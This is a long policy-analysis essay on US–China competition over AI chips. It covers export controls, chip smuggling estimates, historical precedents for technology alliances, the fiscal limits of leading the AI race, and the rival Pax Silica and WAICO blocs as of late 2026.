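In October 2022 the United States went beyond restricting individual companies and limited sales of advanced AI chips, and the equipment to make them, to China as a whole. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2026) describes how NVIDIA then modified its chips to fall just below the limits. The modified chips, the A800 and H800, exchanged data with other chips at 400 gigabytes per second instead of 600. The Chinese laboratory DeepSeek used the H800. The United States banned sales of both chips to China in October 2023, and in December 2024 it restricted high-bandwidth memory and more kinds of chipmaking equipment.

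American companies do not make the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, so the controls needed Dutch and Japanese help. The Netherlands had already kept ASML from selling its best machines to China. In 2023 the Dutch government began requiring export licences for some older models, and Japan began requiring them for 23 types of technology. Neither country publicly names China as a target or keeps a public blacklist like the American one. Both can still approve sales, and neither generally controls the resale of equipment abroad.

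Washington used law and exemptions to get allies to cooperate. In December 2024 it claimed authority over certain foreign chipmaking tools that contained even one American chip, but exempted countries whose own controls matched American policy. An allied government could therefore adopt matching controls or leave its companies subject to the American ones.

The allies' restrictions still allowed substantial sales to China. Direct American exports of chipmaking equipment to China fell from $6.8 billion in 2021 to $2.3 billion in 2025. China's total imports of this equipment rose from $34.7 billion in 2022 to $50.4 billion in 2025, as it bought more from Japan, the Netherlands, Singapore, Malaysia and other countries. These figures overstate how much foreign rivals gained, because American companies also ship from factories in Asia and much of the equipment was for older kinds of chips, which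 the controls allow. Even so, a bill in Congress would threaten allied suppliers with sanctions unless they restrict more sales. American firms have also broken the rules. In February 2026, Applied Materials agreed to pay $252 million over shipments to the Chinese chipmaker SMIC through a South Korean subsidiary.

### The Diffusion Rule

Chinese companies could also get computing power through other countries. In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have extended controls on AI chip exports worldwide.

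| Tier | Countries | Access to advanced AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| I | The United States and 18 close partners, including Britain, Japan and the Netherlands | No licence needed |
| II | Most other countries | Through approved data centres, with limits on total computing power |
| III | Countries including China, Russia and North Korea | Applications normally refused |

The Tier II limits were meant to stop China from building up computing power by proxy. The rule also restricted exports of the trained parameters of the strongest American models, but exempted open-weight models.

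Many governments in Tier II objected to being there. Poland, for instance, was in Tier II even though it is a NATO member. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule, saying it stifled innovation, but it did not formally do so until November 2026. Under the tiers, most of the world's governments would have seen that their access to computing power depended on Washington's opinion of them, and by Farrell and Newman's reasoning that would have encouraged them to seek substitutes. But without the rule, officials could not see where many of the chips were going.

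### Rare earths and a truce

China had its own network hub in the refining of rare earths used in magnets. In September 2025 the United States extended its blacklist to any company at least half owned by companies already on it. The next month China announced that exports of more rare earths and related equipment would need licences, and its rules also covered subsidiaries at least half owned by blacklisted foreign firms. Foreign buyers would have to tell Beijing how they used the materials, so China would be able to monitor foreign manufacturers as well as cut off their supplies. Chinese exports of magnets to the United States, Japan, South Korea and Europe slowed sharply, and in some cases almost stopped.

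In November 2025 each side suspended its new rule for a year. A year later they extended the truce until 10 January 2027, according to Fitzgerald's *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months* (2026). By then Washington had also gone about a year without adding Chinese companies to its main blacklist. The Soviet Union never had leverage over the United States comparable to China's while CoCom existed. In *The twilight of tech unilateralism* (Programmable Mutter, 2025), Farrell argues that American officials had planned as if the United States held all the chokepoints, and then had to moderate their threats to protect American industry.

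### Selling chips to China again

Meanwhile, the Trump administration was relaxing controls on NVIDIA's chip sales to China. It blocked sales of the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market, in April 2025, but approved them that summer in return for 15 percent of the proceeds. In December, President Trump said that NVIDIA could sell China the H200 if the government got 25 percent. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) cites an estimate that the H200 is six times as powerful as the H20.

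The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the rule that permits these sales, caps the number of each product, such as the H200, shipped to China at half the number sold for use in the United States. An American laboratory must also test samples of each shipment before it leaves the country. The chips come from Taiwan, so they pass through American customs to be tested. The government collects its 25 percent there as an import tariff because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

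Supporters of these sales hope to keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology, much as cheap enriched uranium once kept Euratom's members dependent. But Beijing set up its own approval process for imports. According to the Congressional Research Service, an estimated 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong in November 2026 pending import approval.

Leaving 600,000 chips in a warehouse while Chinese laboratories complain of a shortage looks like a clear case of internal balancing, because China is giving up something it badly needs. But Chinese officials may instead be holding out for better chips, and they have reportedly been considering buying a newer NVIDIA product, the RTX Pro 5500. If they allow in whatever NVIDIA offers next, then holding out was more a bargaining tactic than internal balancing.

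### The position in late 2026

In July 2026 the Chinese laboratory Moonshot released its Kimi 3 model. Michael Kratsios, a White House official, said the company had used restricted NVIDIA GB300 systems in Thailand, probably to train its models. Renting chips abroad did not necessarily break American rules. In September the Chinese company Tencent reportedly signed a five-year lease for Oracle data centres in Southeast Asia, which Oracle cancelled two months later under pressure from the American government.

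On 16 November the Commerce Department issued a rule on overseas data centres that requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). It also requires data centres to check who owns and controls their customers. Companies with sales in progress have 90 days to get licences. Companies headquartered in the United States don't need licences if they report certain information. The department formally withdrew the Diffusion Rule at the same time, including its controls on model parameters. The United States thus replaced a worldwide tier system with restrictions on five countries where it suspected smuggling.

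China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted, according to *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (Global Times, 2026). In October, the ministry had already added 23 AI technologies, including large models, to the list of those that Chinese companies may not export freely. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen three days after the American announcement. In *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, Ng (2026) reported that the two held hands and hugged briefly, but reported no settlement over chips.

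### What the controls have achieved

The controls have most clearly affected how much computing power China has. Rhodium Group finds that they keep China's total well below that of the American AI industry. Beijing has reportedly been pressing Washington to relax its controls on high-bandwidth memory, which also suggests that they limit China's computing power. But the controls don't explain the whole gap. Segal puts private AI investment in the United States at more than $109 billion in 2024, so the United States would probably have had a large lead without them.

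Smuggling has made the gap smaller than the rules were meant to make it. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells data on the chip industry, estimates that restricted NVIDIA chips using more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up in China. At 1.5 to 2 kilowatts per chip, including cooling and networking, that would be roughly 750,000 to a million chips. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) explains some of the firm's evidence. The value of the servers China records as coming from Taiwan is 75 times the value Taiwan records shipping to China. Taiwan records where a server goes first, while China records where it was made, so only China's figures count a Taiwanese server that passes through Malaysia as trade between the two.

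This mismatch doesn't prove smuggling, because the category includes ordinary servers that anyone may sell to China. The price is stronger evidence, since servers shipped through Malaysia and Indonesia averaged $350,000 to $450,000 each, far too much for ordinary ones. Nanos and colleagues count at least $11 billion of such trade in 2026. Their total of 1.5 gigawatts also relies on private sources that outsiders can't check, but the customs figures alone suggest large-scale smuggling.

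China's own output of AI chips is harder to measure. In June 2025 the head of the American export control bureau told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 that year. Output has probably grown, but the number of H200s waiting in Hong Kong is three times that estimate. Some of Huawei's earlier chips were made outside China, by TSMC, and Huawei obtained them through front companies.

Model performance is the weakest evidence that the controls have succeeded. By Raschka's measure, Moonshot's best model was only about three months behind, which shows that the controls, as Washington has enforced them, have not kept Chinese models far behind. It does not show that chips are unimportant, since Moonshot may have trained its models on restricted American chips and may also have used distillation. The controls may do more to limit how many customers Chinese companies can serve or how many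 AI systems they can use for research, neither of which is measured by benchmark scores.

### Delay or self-reliance?

David Feith of the Hudson Institute argues for tighter controls. He thinks the H20 and H200 sales made American policy less clear, and he wants Washington to press allies to match its restrictions rather than fill the orders that American firms turn down. Some experts cited by the Congressional Research Service expect China to be short of computing power until at least 2030 and see no reason to ease the shortage sooner. The controls also protect NVIDIA from competition, because Huawei can't have its best designs made at TSMC.

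Critics reply that a ban gives Chinese chipmakers customers they could not otherwise have won. Before the controls, a Chinese laboratory had little reason to struggle with a Huawei chip when it could buy a better one from NVIDIA. Britain's ban on machinery exports helped Belgian and Swiss machine-makers in much the same way.

However, China wanted its own chip industry before the United States imposed the current controls. In 2014, when American companies were selling China more equipment each year, its government announced the goal of leading in every part of the industry by 2030. The government now requires factories that expand to buy at least half of their equipment from Chinese suppliers. Relaxing the controls would therefore not end the drive for self-reliance, though the controls have probably made Chinese companies more willing to take part in it.

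Both sides can be right about different periods. Suppose that without controls China would buy 100 units of computing power a year and make 10 itself, with its own output rising by 5 a year. With controls it could buy only 20, but its own output would double every year.

| Year | New computing power with controls | Without controls |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 + 10 = 30 | 100 + 10 = 110 |
| 2 | 20 + 20 = 40 | 100 + 15 = 115 |
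| 3 | 20 + 40 = 60 | 100 + 20 = 120 |
| 4 | 20 + 80 = 100 | 100 + 25 = 125 |
| 5 | 20 + 160 = 180 | 100 + 30 = 130 |
| Total | 410 | 600 |

Over the five years, the controls reduce China's computing power by almost a third. By the fifth year, though, China is adding more than it would have without them, and makes nearly all of it at home. The controls work if the first four years decide who leads in AI, but they may backfire if the contest lasts twenty years.

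Farrell thinks the Biden administration made this bet. Some of its officials believed that AI might soon be able to improve itself, and that the first country to build such AI would no longer need the leverage it had used up. In 2025, Farrell doubted that AGI was close and thought the strategy was falling apart. AI has since advanced fast enough that the officials' bet looks more reasonable than it did when he was writing.

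The example also assumes that China can double its output every year, which depends mostly on its access to equipment. A chip sold to China adds computing power once, while a chipmaking machine adds more every year. Controls on equipment can therefore slow the growth of China's own chip industry, whereas controls on chips tend to encourage it. The United States also depends most on other countries to refuse sales when it restricts equipment, and China imported $50 billion worth of equipment in 2025.

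## Why technology orders broke down, and the conditions under which they held

Governments design export controls to restrict rivals, but a leading state can also cut off an ally's access to technology. The Soviet Union did this to China in 1960, less than three years after agreeing to help it build an atomic bomb, and in 1969 Soviet and Chinese soldiers fought each other on the border. The American order also came under strain, over gold in the 1960s and Japanese chips in the 1980s, but the alliances survived.

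### The Soviet Union and China

In October 1957, the Soviet Union promised China a model atomic bomb for teaching, with blueprints, along with equipment for enriching uranium and help with missiles. American law at the time still forbade giving bomb designs even to Britain. Until that year, the Soviet Union had mostly limited its nuclear help to civilian projects, such as a research reactor and training for physicists. *Between Aid and Restriction* (Shen and Xia, 2012) attributes the change to Soviet politics: Mao Zedong backed Nikita Khrushchev after senior colleagues tried to remove him as party leader in June 1957, and Khrushchev repaid Mao with nuclear technology.

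Moscow withheld its best technology from China. Soviet lecturers there could describe only the parts of a 1951 bomb design that they had worked on. The R-2 missiles that China received were an improved version of the German V-2, and the Soviet army had already retired them. The Soviet Union also withheld the hardest part of enrichment, the barrier that separates the isotopes, as the United States did with Euratom. Nie Rongzhen, who ran China's weapons programme, concluded that the Soviets meant to stay well ahead.

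China also wanted nuclear submarines. According to the Wilson Center's *The Secret Negotiations of N.S. Khrushchev and Mao Zedong, July-August 1958*, the Soviet defence ministry had orders not to show China working models of atomic weapons or of missile technology for ships. Moscow instead proposed a joint submarine fleet and a radio station on the Chinese coast to direct Soviet submarines in the Pacific. Mao was furious. In the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Minutes of Conversation, Mao Zedong and Ambassador Yudin* (1958), he asks the Soviet ambassador, "Why would you have to have fifty percent of the ownership?" He would accept advisers, but no political conditions. He added that it would do China good if Moscow refused some of its requests, because China would have to work harder to rely on itself.

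A half share was not outrageous, since America's allies accepted a 61 percent American share in Intelsat six years later. But the submarines would have been in Chinese ports, while Intelsat's satellites were in orbit. The Soviet Union had controlled the Chinese harbour of Port Arthur until 1955, and Mao saw the fleet as an attempt to regain such privileges.

A month later, without consulting Moscow, China began shelling Jinmen, an island held by the rival Chinese government on Taiwan. Khrushchev had to threaten the United States publicly on China's behalf. The Chinese then recovered an unexploded American Sidewinder missile, kept it for months while the Soviets asked to see it, and finally handed it over without its heat-seeking part.

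On 20 June 1959, the Soviet Union wrote to China that it was suspending delivery of a model atomic bomb, which had been sitting in guarded railway cars for about half a year. Its stated reason was that news of the delivery could wreck nuclear test ban talks with the United States and Britain. China named its own bomb project 596, after the year and month of the letter. In July 1960 the Soviet Union recalled its experts in every field from China. The People's Daily, as quoted by Taiwan Today, put their number at 1,300 or more and said that the Soviet Union had also scrapped hundreds of agreements. The Soviet embassy explained the recall in *Note, the Soviet Embassy in Beijing to the Ministry of Foreign Affairs* (1960), from the Wilson Center Digital Archive, complaining that Chinese officials had pressed anti-Soviet pamphlets on the experts, spied on them and burned their recommendations.

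The Soviets had promised to help build 30 nuclear projects. Nine were complete, and another nine had to close for lack of equipment. China nevertheless tested a bomb on 16 October 1964. Shen and Xia think the Soviet withdrawal slowed the programme and may have made Mao more determined. They also quote a Soviet embassy secretary who called the 1959 decision a blunder because it came too late to stop the bomb and left Moscow with no leverage.

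China had received a great deal of Soviet aid but had very little say, which only partly explains its break with Moscow. By 1959 Khrushchev was secure at home and no longer needed Mao's support, so Moscow was getting less in return for its help. Both governments still saw the United States as their main enemy, but Khrushchev wanted calmer relations with it and Mao did not. The Soviet Union also bordered China and had a large army, which by Walt's reasoning made depending on it more frightening than depending on a country across an ocean.

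### Why the dollar lost its link to gold

Under the system agreed at Bretton Woods in 1944, other governments fixed their currencies to the dollar, and the United States promised to sell them gold at $35 an ounce. Governments could adjust their exchange rates if they were in serious trouble. Prabhakar (2010) argues in *Hegemonic Stability Theory and the 20th Century International Economy* that this design came from domestic politics more than from American dominance. American exporters wanted foreign customers, and voters in many countries wanted full employment and social insurance, which the rigid gold standard of the 1920s had made harder to provide.

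As trade grew, other countries needed more dollars in reserve. They could get them only if the United States paid out more than it took in, for instance through aid, investment and the cost of troops abroad. In 1960 the economist Robert Triffin pointed out that this could not last. If the United States stopped supplying dollars, trade would suffer, and if it continued, foreigners would eventually hold more dollars than it could redeem in gold.

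Suppose the leading state has gold worth 20 units of its currency, and foreigners hold 10 units. If their holdings grow by 7 percent a year and the gold stock stays the same, the two are equal after about ten years. After that, the state can keep its promise to exchange currency for gold only if some holders never ask. Each central bank is happy to wait if the others wait, but if it expects them to ask for gold, it wants to ask first.

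The actual figures were worse because American gold reserves also fell, from about $24.5 billion in 1949 to $18 billion in 1960 and $11 billion in 1970. That year, foreign governments and central banks held roughly twice that much in dollars. France, which was building its own nuclear force and relied less on American protection, began exchanging large amounts of dollars for gold in 1965. West Germany promised in writing in 1967 that it would not. Prabhakar attributes the support of its central bank, the Bundesbank, partly to the country's security ties with the United States. In effect, West Germany paid for American troops by holding dollars it might have preferred to exchange.

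In the late 1960s, spending on the Vietnam War and new social programmes helped push up American inflation, which made the official gold price of $35 an ounce look increasingly unrealistic. On 15 August 1971, President Nixon stopped selling gold to foreign governments and put a 10 percent surcharge on many imports, without consulting US allies. He dropped the surcharge in December, after they agreed to raise the value of their currencies against the dollar. By March 1973, the main currencies were floating.

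A declining hegemon could no longer afford to keep its promise, as Gilpin would have expected. But the United States also broke the rules and made its allies bear much of the adjustment, which a weak state could not have done. The dollar remained the world's main reserve currency because nothing could replace it.

The alliance survived partly because the Soviet army was still in East Germany. In May 1971 the US Senate had rejected a proposal to halve the number of American troops in Europe, so the monetary quarrel did not spread to defence. Prabhakar argues that exporters and companies with factories abroad also helped keep markets open without the old rules, much as the City of London had done in Krasner's account of Britain.

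According to Bailin, the Group of Seven, formed in the mid-1970s, was meant to replace American predominance with collective leadership. At its 1978 summit in Bonn, the United States agreed to raise its domestic oil prices, while other members accepted measures unpopular at home, such as deficit spending. Every member was tempted to back out and let the others make the sacrifice. Bailin thinks the group's small size and regular meetings helped members resist, which fits Snidal's argument about joint leadership. But the United States was still by far the largest member, so the G7 is not clear evidence that a group can do without a leader.

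### Japan catches up

In 1986, Japanese companies passed American ones in worldwide semiconductor sales. They were especially strong in memory chips, which Intel had stopped making the year before. American manufacturers accused the Japanese companies of selling below cost while keeping foreign chips out of Japan.

In September 1986, the Japanese government agreed to stop its companies from selling chips too cheaply in the United States and other countries. In a secret letter, it also accepted the American industry's hope that foreign firms would have 20 percent of the Japanese market within five years, about twice their share at the time. When the US government decided that Japan was not complying, it put 100 percent tariffs on $300 million worth of Japanese goods in April 1987. Foreign firms' share reached 20 percent at the end of 1992.

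The agreement did not save American memory-chip makers. Higher prices increased Japanese profits and made it easier for Samsung of South Korea to enter the market. The American industry regained first place in the early 1990s mainly because it was strong in processors, which the agreement had done little to help.

The dispute over the FS-X fighter involved the alliance more directly. Japan wanted to develop its own aircraft, but the United States pressed it to buy an American one. In 1987 they settled on a joint redesign of the American F-16. Members of Congress then objected that the United States would be training a future competitor in aerospace. President George H. W. Bush renegotiated the deal in 1989 to give American firms about 40 percent of production and to withhold the source code for the flight controls, so Japanese engineers wrote their own software. The resulting aircraft, the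 F-2, entered service in 2000 at several times the price of an F-16, and Japan bought fewer than 100.

Japan could have afforded far larger armed forces. It spent about 1 percent of its national income on defence in the 1980s, compared with about 6 percent in the United States. The politician Shintaro Ishihara suggested in a 1989 book that Japan could upset the military balance by selling its chips to the Soviet Union instead of the United States. No Japanese government tried this, because more than a third of Japan's exports went to the American market and American forces protected Japan from a Soviet fleet based across the Sea of Japan. Rearmament would also have alarmed the neighbours Japan had invaded, and the constitution restricted it and most voters opposed it.

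This fits Wohlforth's view that balancing can leave a state worse off, and Walt's view that states respond to threats. American tariffs threatened profits but not Japan's survival. The case can't show what Japan would have done if it had overtaken the United States, because Japan's asset bubble burst around 1990 and it stopped catching up.

### What the orders that lasted had in common

These disputes, together with the arrangements for nuclear technology, satellites and export controls, suggest six conditions that might hold a technology order together:

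- **Leader's gain.** The leader gets more from the order than it pays.
- **Allies' gain.** The allies do better inside than outside.
- **Common threat.** Leader and allies fear the same state.
- **Restraint.** The allies can believe that the leader won't abuse its position.
- **Costly exit.** An ally can leave, but at a price.
- **New terms.** The members can renegotiate when their circumstances change.

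| Order | Leader's gain | Allies' gain | Common threat | Restraint | Costly exit | New terms | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NATO's nuclear arrangements | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Yes | Held, though France left the military command |
| Intelsat | Until the 1980s | Yes | Weak | Partly | Yes | Yes | Held for about 20 years |
| CoCom | Yes | Partly | Until 1991 | Mostly | Yes | Yes | Held until the threat ended |
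| American alliance with Japan | Yes | Yes | Until 1991, then weaker | Partly | Yes | Yes | Held |
| Dollar's link to gold | Not by 1971 | Yes | Yes | Weakening | Yes | With difficulty | Ended, but the alliances held |
| Soviet nuclear aid to China | Until about 1958 | Partly | Yes, but no agreed response | No | Yes | No | Broke |

Technology orders seem to hold only while both sides gain from them. The United States ended its promise to exchange dollars for gold when it became too expensive, and lost interest in protecting Intelsat once competition suited it better. Khrushchev stopped helping Mao when he no longer needed him. But this condition is close to true by definition, because it is easy to conclude that a government gains from an order simply because it stays. To test the condition properly, an analyst would have to estimate the gains before knowing whether the order held.

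The ability to renegotiate is more informative, since it was present in all four orders that held and weak or absent in the two that didn't. Intelsat's treaty called for permanent terms to replace the interim ones, and CoCom's members shortened their lists when the allies rebelled. At Bretton Woods, by contrast, governments had made it easy to adjust every major currency except the dollar. The cause could also run the other way, since governments that want to stay together will usually find a way to change the terms.

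A common threat helps hold a technology order together, particularly when the leader asks its allies to give something up. CoCom, which required allies to forgo sales, did not long outlast the Soviet Union. The US alliance with Japan, which offered Japan protection and a market, continued long after the Soviet collapse. Restraint by the leader also helps, but an order can survive lapses. The United States used the import surcharge of 1971 and the pipeline sanctions of 1982 to try to force allies to comply, and neither drove an ally out.

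Leaving was difficult in every case in the table, including the one that broke down, so the table can't show whether an order needs leaving to be difficult. In Eastern Europe, the Soviet Union used tanks to keep its allies from leaving, and its bloc lasted about forty years. When Soviet leaders made it clear in 1989 that they would no longer use force, the bloc collapsed within months. An order can therefore last when its members aren't free to leave, but nobody can tell how much those members support it.

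Six cases are too few to test six conditions, which can combine in 64 ways. The United States also led five of the six orders, all during the Cold War, so any feature of the country, such as its distance from its allies, its wealth or its elected government, could explain why its orders lasted better than the Soviet one. It is reasonable to look for these conditions in an AI order, but finding four of the six wouldn't justify predicting that the order will survive.

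### Can a state afford to lead in AI?

In October 2026 the historian Niall Ferguson, the Oxford doctoral researcher Lisa Klaassen and the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt argued in Foreign Affairs that the leader's costs could decide the AI contest. Huxiu's *谷歌前CEO与斯坦福学者联合撰文* (2026), a Chinese translation with an editors' summary, sets out their "trilemma", in which a great power can probably have two of technological leadership, worldwide commitments and generous welfare, but will struggle to pay for all three. The outcome may therefore depend on who can finance the race rather than who reaches AGI first.

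Britain is their main precedent. It nearly doubled naval spending between 1900 and 1914, partly because of the race *Dreadnought* set off, and introduced old-age pensions in 1908. By 1945 two world wars had raised its debt to about 249 percent of national income, and it gave up much of its empire while building a welfare state.

Britain before 1914 is weaker support for the trilemma than it looks, because the government paid for both battleships and pensions by raising taxes. The world wars made the combination unaffordable. The United States also pursued all three aims in the 1960s, with the moon programme, the Vietnam War and public health insurance for the elderly. It lost the dollar's link to gold, but its federal debt fell from about 44 percent of national income in 1960 to 27 percent in 1970, because the economy grew faster than the debt.

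A simple formula shows why growth matters so much. If b is debt as a share of national income, r the interest rate on it, g the growth rate of national income (including inflation) and p the deficit before interest, then each year b changes by roughly

(r − g)b + p

American federal debt held by the public is about 100 percent of national income, so b is close to 1. If interest and growth are both 4 percent, the debt ratio rises only by p. If AI raised growth to 6 percent and interest stayed at 4, the government could run a deficit before interest of 2 percent of national income forever without the ratio rising. In an economy of $29 trillion, the size of America's in 2024, that would be about $580 billion a year. The actual deficit before interest that year was a little over 3 percent, so the ratio would still have risen, but more slowly. If companies borrowed so much for data centres that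 interest rates also reached 6 percent, the benefit would disappear.

Ferguson, Klaassen and Schmidt point out that the American government spent about $881 billion on interest in 2024, slightly more than the $874 billion it spent on defence. These payments constrain the budget, but AI is a very small part of the problem. According to Segal, the government put about $3.3 billion into non-military AI research in the 2025 fiscal year, less than half a percent of that interest bill. Private investors spend far more, roughly $109 billion in 2024, but even five times that amount would be less than the government's interest payments, and taxpayers would not owe it.

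The trilemma is about what a state can afford, so private money eases it, at least while investors are willing to pay. If they stopped, the US government would have to either pay for data centres itself or fall behind. China relies more on state banks and public borrowing, so the state bears more of the cost of its AI programme from the start, but it has fewer alliances to pay for.

The economist Andrew Watt, replying to the article the day after it appeared, thought it confused money with real resources. A government that borrows in a currency it issues can always make the payments, so in his view American debt is a matter for prudent policy and not "a crushing burden". Britain after 1945, by contrast, needed dollars, which it could not print and had to borrow from the United States. But a government that creates too much money gets inflation, as the United States found in the 1970s. Watt's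 point still suggests looking at what each country physically lacks. Ferguson and his co-authors say that the United States has the best chips but an ageing electricity grid, while China has plenty of power but too few advanced chips. Borrowing can pay for a power line, but it can't get one built this year. *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, a paper published in June (Ferguson 2026), already treats physical and financial limits as the only constraints on the race.

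Voters may set a lower limit than either. *The End of Primacy Without Pain* (Wertheim, 2026) argues that American foreign policy has become more demanding while Americans have wanted their government to concentrate on problems at home. A government in that position can cut its commitments abroad or make its allies pay more for them. Charging allies more raises its own gain from the order but lowers theirs, which gives them more reason to look for another supplier.

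## The American and Chinese AI blocs and how other states respond

The United States leads a group called Pax Silica, and China leads the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Since July 2026, governments that want a second supplier of AI have also had a second organisation to join. The US government says its partners can't be serious members of both, but several of them are trying to avoid choosing.

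### What Washington offers and asks

Jacob Helberg, the State Department's under secretary for economic affairs, launched Pax Silica on 12 December 2025 with Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia, Israel and Britain. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) joined next, according to the Hudson Institute (2026), and India followed in February 2026. ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026) counts 25 signatories by August 2026, and 35 for a separate, looser statement on AI. Canada attended the launch as a guest, according to NE Global's *U.S. launches "Pax Silica" initiative to unleash AI potential*, but was still not a member that summer. The Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump's 'Pax Silica' needs to succeed* notes that "pax" with a modifier, as in Pax Romana, means peace under a dominant power.

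The *Pax Silica Declaration* is a short list of intentions, with no quotas, votes, deadlines or penalties. The signatories want to work together on everything from minerals and energy to chips and frontier models. They will "endeavor to provide access to trusted partners to the full stack" of AI technology, and they agree that they should cooperate to protect sensitive technologies. The *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership* of June 2026 is looser. In it, governments support "pro-growth" regulation and plan to explore exporting AI systems together.

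In July 2025 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to support exports of complete packages of American AI, in which a group of companies supplies the chips, data centres, models, security and applications. Agencies such as the Export-Import Bank can help finance these exports with loans and guarantees. A foreign health ministry that buys a package gets parts that work together, but switching to another supplier will be expensive because its staff and software will depend on those companies.

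Pax Silica has little public money. In March 2026 the State Department said it intended to put $250 million into a Pax Silica Fund, but Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) could not establish how much of it Congress had approved or the department had spent. Marshall Plan aid was about fifty times as large, even before adjusting for inflation. The department also offered up to $50 million for a system to verify cargo, starting in Panama, which could help catch smuggled chips. Most of what the United States can offer therefore belongs to private companies. Bean, in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, found few tangible results by mid-2026, though he still considered the group the best available vehicle for American technology policy.

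In return, Washington wants partners to stay out of rival groups. In August 2026, Reuters' *US to Tell Partners They Must Pick Sides in AI Race* (2026) revealed a draft letter warning countries that they would lose their place in the American coalition if they also joined China's. Stanciuc (2026), in *Pax Silica*, reports that the draft was meant for all 35 signatories of the looser statement. The draft read, "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing." The State Department would not comment on the leak, but by October it was telling reporters that countries "can't be trusted partners in Pax Silica while substantively engaging" in rival initiatives, according to ABC News' *As the US and China form AI blocs, countries are increasingly torn* (2026). The word "substantively" lets American officials decide case by case how much engagement is too much.

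On 15 November, ten members went further and signed the San Francisco Declaration, which proposed five working groups on topics such as supply chains and technology security but left open how the groups would operate. This looks a little like the smaller club that Stone and colleagues would expect a very large leader to prefer. But the ten were the seven founders plus Qatar, the UAE and India, and they signed at an event for founders, so it is too early to say Washington has given up on the other members.

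### What Beijing offers and asks

Twenty-nine countries signed the agreement to create the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, with the UN Secretary-General present. They included Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela (The Next Web, *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization*). South Africa, Kenya, Pakistan and most Southeast Asian countries also joined. Vietnam, Iran, Brunei, Togo and Sudan signed on 31 July (Fudan University, *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives*, 2026), and the total had reached 38 by mid-August. China's legislature ratified the agreement in November, according to a Foreign Ministry briefing cited in Mchunu's *China Ratifies Its New World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026).

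Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, examines the WAICO agreement article by article. WAICO deals only with civilian AI. Its tasks include matching countries that need AI with countries that can supply it, aligning technical standards, training people and encouraging open-source development. Any state may apply to join, and the agreement sets no criteria for admission. A member can leave by giving a year's notice.

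A Council of all the members makes decisions, with a quorum of two-thirds. It is supposed to decide by consensus, but if that fails, two-thirds of the members present and voting can pass a proposal. The agreement takes effect after three ratifications, so the Council could start very small.

| Members | Needed for a quorum | Votes to pass a proposal at bare quorum | Votes to pass if everyone attends |
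|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 29 | 20 | 14 | 20 |
| 38 | 26 | 18 | 26 |

(Magliveras gives 13 votes instead of 14 for a Council of 29, but 13 is slightly less than two-thirds of 20. He also says that one member could pass a decision in a Council of three. That would be possible only if the other member present abstained.)

China therefore has no veto. If all 38 members attended and voted, it would need 12 others to help it block a proposal, whereas the United States could block anything in Intelsat by itself in 1964. Going without a veto is a smaller concession for China than it would have been for the United States, because Intelsat's members were voting on the satellites themselves. WAICO's Council cannot make a Chinese company release a model or keep one available, so China can lose a vote there without losing anything it values much.

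China will probably have more influence through money and staff than through votes. The headquarters are in Shanghai. Members will pay on a scale based on the Universal Postal Union's, which has ten contribution classes and a special one for the poorest countries. The Council can also accept money from other governments, companies and individuals. President Xi promised that China would fund 5,000 AI research projects, along with training programmes and cooperation centres, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Why Sovereign Infrastructure Is Emerging as the Next Competitive Advantage*.

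China's more valuable offer is outside WAICO. Anyone can download the open-weight models, and Chinese companies often supply the data centres and networks to run them at little or no cost, according to Emily Weinstein, a former Commerce Department official quoted in Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026). She compared this with Huawei, which became a leading supplier of telephone networks in poorer countries partly because Chinese state banks lent its customers the money to buy them. She worries that countries will end up with Chinese infrastructure that doesn't work with American systems.

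Beijing asks for political support more than for exclusivity. In July it submitted a paper to the United Nations organised around "digital sovereignty", the idea that each country may choose its own path in digital technology. Stanciuc (2026), in *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose*, notes that the phrase comes from earlier Chinese proposals but that an organisation now backs it. Magliveras cites an analysis for the Carnegie Endowment suggesting that China will use WAICO to influence debates at the UN. A position agreed by 38 governments would carry more weight there than China's alone.

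### Two kinds of leadership

*Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), published by China's state news agency Xinhua, presents WAICO as a way to make AI "an international public good". This language matches Kindleberger's idea of a benevolent leader. The American draft letter is closer to Gilpin's idea of a coercive leader, although it demands obedience rather than money.

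In a less flattering explanation of the contrast, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution argues that Beijing has to win over other countries because it is still building a coalition, while Washington already has a network of allies. China can also be generous with open-weight models because an extra download costs it almost nothing. It has a near-monopoly on rare earths, and it has been as coercive with them as Washington has been with chips. Its models may not stay freely available either. Beijing was considering limits on overseas access to them in the summer of 2026, according to *US Issues Ultimatum to Countries in AI Race* (2026), and in October it put large models on its list of controlled exports. Both powers seem to be coercive with the goods they dominate and generous where they have competition.

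The American ultimatum may not achieve much. Suppose again that the best American model is worth 10 to a country and the best Chinese open-weight model 7, and that WAICO membership adds 1 through benefits such as research grants and a vote. If the country obeys the letter and leaves WAICO, it loses only 1, because it can still download Chinese models. The demand is therefore easy to meet, but Washington gains little from compliance.

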